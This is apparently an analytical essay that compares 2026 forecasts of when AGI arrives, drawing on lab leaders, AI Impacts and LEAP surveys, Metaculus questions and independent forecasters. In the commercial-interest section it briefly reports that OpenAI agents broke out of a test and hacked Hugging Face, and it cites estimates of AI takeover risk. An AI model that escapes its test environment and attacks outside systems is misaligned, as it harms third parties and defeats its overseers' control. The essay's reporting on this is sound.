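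Days later, he called the term very poorly defined but also suggested that AGI had sort of arrived, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman was speaking at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer by itself. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected one big moment. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had tied contractual terms to the arrival of AGI. Once the word no longer had that legal force, the company could use it more freely.

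These claims are compatible if they use "AGI" in different senses. One old meaning is generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while even the first large language models were general, if not very clever. In that sense, AGI arrived years ago. In August, Altman presumably meant something more capable than the models then on sale, and that could still be a few months away. Someone who has seen the term used both ways could reasonably conclude that it no longer means much.

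OpenAI's own charter sets a harder test, since it requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" across most of the economy. Three days after Brockman's remark, the company published figures showing that its agents usually need help with a day's work in AI research. The figures run only to July, so they mostly describe models older than Astra. Still, OpenAI has every reason to make its agents work well in AI research, and systems that usually need help there hardly meet the charter's standard. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles test how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks, saw meaningful progress in Astra's high score but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that an eight-year-old could surely still do trivial things that Astra fails at.

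Brockman's claim was premature by the charter's definition, and even more so by Amodei's. Altman's forecast to TIME was close to Amodei's in date, but nothing suggests that the internal system has to outperform Nobel laureates.

### Google DeepMind and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins, has kept to one definition. He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he has generally given later dates than Amodei. Since he usually speaks of years from now, his forecasts also need converting:

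| Stated | Wording, in brief | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably 3–5 years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| March 2025 | 5–10 years | March 2030 to March 2035 |
| January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade | Median around 2030 |
| April 2026 | Very good chance within 5 years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026 | 3–5 years, give or take a year | June 2029 to June 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

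Hassabis gave the 50% figure in a conversation with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His statements from April, June and October appear in a chronology by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He made the October statement in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, saying he was "updating nearer and nearer".

That is a fair description of 2026. Between June and October, the midpoint of Hassabis's window moved fourteen months earlier, from June 2030 to April 2029. The trend is less clear over a longer period, because in January 2025 his window was centred on January 2029, three months earlier than the latest midpoint. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, also notes that news outlets disagree about what he had said before.

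Hassabis's definition is stricter than Amodei's about consistency but looser about the level of ability. He wants AI to be consistent across everything the mind can do, so a system that wins mathematics competitions but fails at simple arithmetic doesn't qualify. Amodei's definition covers "most relevant fields", which allows a few weaknesses. But Amodei wants AI to be better than the best people, while Hassabis mostly wants it to match them.

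The exception is originality. Hassabis has long said that AGI should be able to invent a hypothesis as well as prove one, or invent a game as good as Go as well as play it. In his Einstein test, developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein already had special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The system would have to find the remaining steps, above all that matter curves space and time.

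The test separates discovery from recall well, but it would be difficult to run. A single modern sentence in the training data could give the answer away. Today's models also learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Very few people could pass the test, which makes this part of Hassabis's definition close to Amodei's Nobel laureate standard.

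In late 2025 Hassabis thought AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models. He has said that models fall short because they stop learning when their training ends, plan poorly over long periods and perform unevenly. In April 2026 he also called computing power the biggest bottleneck. According to 澎湃新闻, one reason for his shorter forecast in October was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. That would be weak evidence, since progress on a specialised system for designing drugs gives little indication of when a single system will have the full range of human abilities.

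Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has changed his mind much less. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In December 2025 he repeated the 50% chance by 2028, this time for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. He expects "full AGI", which could also match the achievements of exceptional people, some years later. Hassabis and Amodei have something closer to full AGI in mind, so Legg's 2028 date shouldn't count as support for theirs. He deserves some credit for his median, which looked very early in 2011 and is now fairly ordinary.

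### Musk, Suleyman and LeCun

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, comes closest to Amodei's dates. In Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be no later than 2027. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. He didn't say how to measure either, and his record is poor. He had earlier said that AGI might arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

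Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks, and that most tasks of people who work at a computer would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months, between February and August 2027. He compares AI with an ordinary lawyer or accountant, so the capability he predicts is easier to reach than the one Amodei forecasts. The automation he predicts is harder to reach because firms also have to adopt the technology, and Amodei expects such effects to lag behind the AI itself.

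Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the whole approach is wrong. Language models learn mostly from text, which in his view contains too little about how the world works. He compares their training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

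That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has learned how objects move and what happens when you push a cup off a table. LeCun therefore wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data, build an internal model of the world, and use it to plan and predict the results of its actions. He has started a company to do this. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, similarly complains in Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet.

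LeCun's argument is stronger about robots than about powerful AI. Models trained largely on text now prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't, which is hard to explain if the models can't reason. Amodei's definition also doesn't require a body. Even if LeCun is right that a child learns far more efficiently than these models, Amodei could still be right about the date if companies can keep making up for the inefficiency with more computing power.

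### The commercial-interest objection

Nearly all these people run companies that need enormous sums, and investors pay more for a technology they expect to transform the economy soon. The sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. They say the vague promise of AGI attracts billions in investment and helps executives avoid accountability.

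The timing gives them some support. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) points out that OpenAI published its June plan on the day it confirmed that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Brockman announced the AGI era at a product launch. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI buys, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Anthropic added its claim about faster research to a prospectus, although exaggeration is riskiest there because investors can sue over misleading statements.

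Self-interest explains why lab leaders would talk about AGI often and define it generously, but it explains their dates less well. If it were the main cause of those dates, forecasters with nothing to sell should expect AI to take much longer. Yet the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI, expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, before OpenAI's target for its less demanding automated researcher. This isn't a fully independent check, since Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and much of the group's recent evidence comes from Anthropic. Self-interest can also favor skepticism about language models, since LeCun's company needs investors who believe they are a dead end.

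Some leaders are now asking for limits on their own industry, which is an unlikely way to attract investors. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer", and Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Altman told Axios (2026) he suspected that progress would from now on depend on how quickly companies advance on alignment and safety. In June, Altman and Pachocki had called for an international organisation that could help the world slow development when needed. A sceptic could reply that warnings also advertise how powerful a product is, and that rules may burden smaller competitors more.

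Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than statements. After its agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It added further restrictions in August because of Astra's hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by another 59%, but OpenAI found that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI accepted a delay to its most advanced work, but it sacrificed less than the pause alone would suggest.

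## Expert surveys, Metaculus and independent forecasters

Most AI researchers don't run AI companies and have less to gain from predicting an early date. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its largest survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those invited took part. Most groups responded at similar rates, but people with strong views about AI's future may still have been more likely to answer.

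The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% year in 2022 survey | 50% year in 2016 survey |
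|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey from 2023 therefore records what researchers thought before most of the progress that Amodei relies on.

### How AI Impacts pools the answers

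Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve with a long right-hand tail, called a gamma distribution, to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the pooled forecast from N people is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N.

This kind of average can hide disagreement. If nine researchers out of ten give HLMI a 1% chance by 2027 and the tenth gives it 91%, the average is 10%, a figure none of them gave. The real answers varied widely, so some of the average probability for early years probably comes from a minority who expect HLMI very soon. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

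### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

The median dates for machines being able to do every task and every job are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in the earlier surveys too. The two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job.

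Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they mention two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date.

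The answers also depended on how the question was asked. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. Many researchers seem to have had no settled date in mind and to have worked one out from the figures in the question. The change between surveys with the same wording is therefore more informative than any single year.

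The respondents also had doubts about the feedback loop in Amodei's argument. The median respondent gave an "even chance" that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after HLMI.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, as *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) points out. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's own forecast was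 little better, a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### LEAP and the AAAI survey

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

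The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

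The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen at all this century. To get an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach

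0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%,

which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, though combining medians from different questions is only approximate.

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast. LEAP's standard requires less ability than a Nobel laureate's and excludes physical work. It is stricter in that it covers every occupation, and the panel might take a while to agree that a system qualifies, but neither seems likely to add decades.

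The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. About 84% of the growth experts expected over eight months had appeared within 18 days. This error is a reason to think the panel was still underestimating the pace of progress. It doesn't prove that 2050 is too late a date for automating every office job, because that requires more than completing longer software tasks.

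People often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in arguments about when AGI will arrive, although it didn't include a question about dates. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can believe that and still expect AGI soon if they think the missing ideas will come quickly. Hassabis, who thought in late 2025 that one or two more breakthroughs were probably necessary, now expects AGI within two or three years. The AAAI result is therefore stronger evidence against Amodei's reasons for his forecast than against the date itself.

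More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Forecasters choose which questions to answer, so those who answer AI questions are probably more interested in AI than most people. However, they can change their predictions at any time, and the site scores them. Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, each with detailed criteria.

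The weaker one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to do all of the following:

- Pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text.
- Work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense reveals the answer.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages.
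- Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The stricter question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy that lists the criteria in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, in which the judges do their best to identify the machine. With suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions. It must average 90% on a large exam covering many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

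In this table, the brackets give the middle half of the forecast, from the 25% point to the 75% point.

| Date of reading | Weaker question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) |
| February 2025 | — | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | — |
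| Mid-2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| After November 10, 2026 | — | April 2030 |

On Metaculus, the weaker forecast moved about nine months later between December 2024 and mid-2026, so the expected wait shortened by roughly half the time that passed. The stricter forecast moved from April 4, 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 that October, and now stands at April 15, 2030. After 21 months of rapid progress, it is eleven days later than it was at the start. The same question could have been used to report that AGI was receding in 2025 and approaching quickly in 2026.

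Neither question matches Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Amodei requires only that AI can operate existing equipment through a computer, which is easier than assembling a model car. A powerful AI might also fail the long Turing test, because its developers may have had no reason to train it to pass for human. But the exam and programming thresholds are far below the level of a Nobel laureate, and neither question requires weeks of independent work or millions of copies. The stricter question could therefore resolve well before powerful AI arrives or some time after.

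Metaculus's forecasts don't fit together well either. In mid-2026 the median forecast was 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Added to the site's September 2027 date for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before its date for an AI that could build the Ferrari. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the stricter AGI question. Still, the gap suggests that the robotics requirement accounts for part of the later date.

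### Putting a survey and Amodei on one scale

Amodei's January 2025 statement that AI smarter than almost all humans was "most likely" in 2026–2027 looks very different from the AI Impacts result. Expressing both as a probability by the end of 2027 and as a median year makes them easier to compare.

| Forecast | Chance by end of 2027 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on HLMI, October 2023 | About 10% | 2047 |
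| Amodei, if he meant the modal years | Perhaps 35% | About 2029 |
| Amodei, if he meant better than even odds | Over 50% | 2027 at the latest |

The numbers in the middle row are illustrative and come from the invented forecast used earlier to distinguish mode from median. Under the interpretation in the bottom row, the medians are 20 years apart. Metaculus forecasts can be used to roughly break down that gap, because forecasters there have answered the same questions repeatedly and have answered easier and harder questions at the same time.

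The age of the data accounts for about 8 years. Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus median for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, and AI researchers may have revised their views by a similar amount. Definition accounts for perhaps 5 more. HLMI includes physical work, and in December 2024 the Metaculus question with the robotics task and the harder Turing test had a median five years later than the weaker question. That leaves

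20 − 8 − 5 = 7 years

of real disagreement, or about 5 years if Amodei meant the mode.

The calculation assumes that researchers change their minds as quickly as people on Metaculus do, but LEAP suggests that many experts don't. Its figures are from spring 2026 and exclude physical work, so they need hardly any adjustment for being out of date or for including robotics. The median is still 2050 or later, so Amodei and this panel disagree by at least two decades.

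### The revisions of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in early November, led several independent analysts to give earlier dates or put more weight on early ones. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In 2022, Cotra's median for AI of roughly this kind was 2040. The assumption of compounding is weak because METR measured only one speedup in progress, which isn't enough to determine how quickly the speedup itself will grow.

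Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance that AI will actually take over in 2027 at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Patel, who had argued for a year and a half that models' limited ability to learn holds back their usefulness at work, now expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

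Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Mowshowitz would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but also thinks that many of the revisions were due months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this pace.

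These revisions move in the same direction, but they mostly respond to one METR assessment of Anthropic, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. If METR has misjudged the role of AI in Anthropic's progress, the case for all of them is weaker.

Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027. As Voss describes the argument, one generation of Nvidia chips gave 3 times the performance for 1.7 times the power, so performance per watt rose by a factor of about 1.8. The next generation gave 2.5 times the performance, again for 1.7 times the power, and used twice the chip area. Performance per watt rose by a factor of only about 1.5, and performance per unit of area by just 1.25. Dettmers adds that some recent gains came from using less precise numbers, and that companies can't keep reducing precision forever.

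This is a good reason to doubt that cheap computing power will keep growing as it has. It is a less convincing reason to expect AI progress to stall, because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, and METR didn't think faster growth in training compute explained Anthropic's acceleration. No stall had appeared by December 2026.

### Whose forecasts have come true

Todd compared forecasts with about eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast was more optimistic than most for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. It predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but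 the best score in September was 94%.

The exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for the next six months took six to eighteen months, or one to three times as long. In January 2025 the middle of Amodei's window was two years away. Multiplying that by one to three gives two to six years, or early 2027 to early 2031. This is a rough correction because the rule comes from much shorter and easier predictions, but it allows for commercial optimism without dismissing the forecast.

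Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, and different measures might have made the sceptics look more accurate. For instance, forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who calls claims of imminent AGI marketing, misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. He called a July 2025 forecast of the progress that followed "pure fantasy".

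Accuracy in predicting the next year or so may be weak evidence of who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 about equally well, and the small advantage of those who expected HLMI later wasn't statistically significant. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when AI with such scores will be able to do whole jobs.
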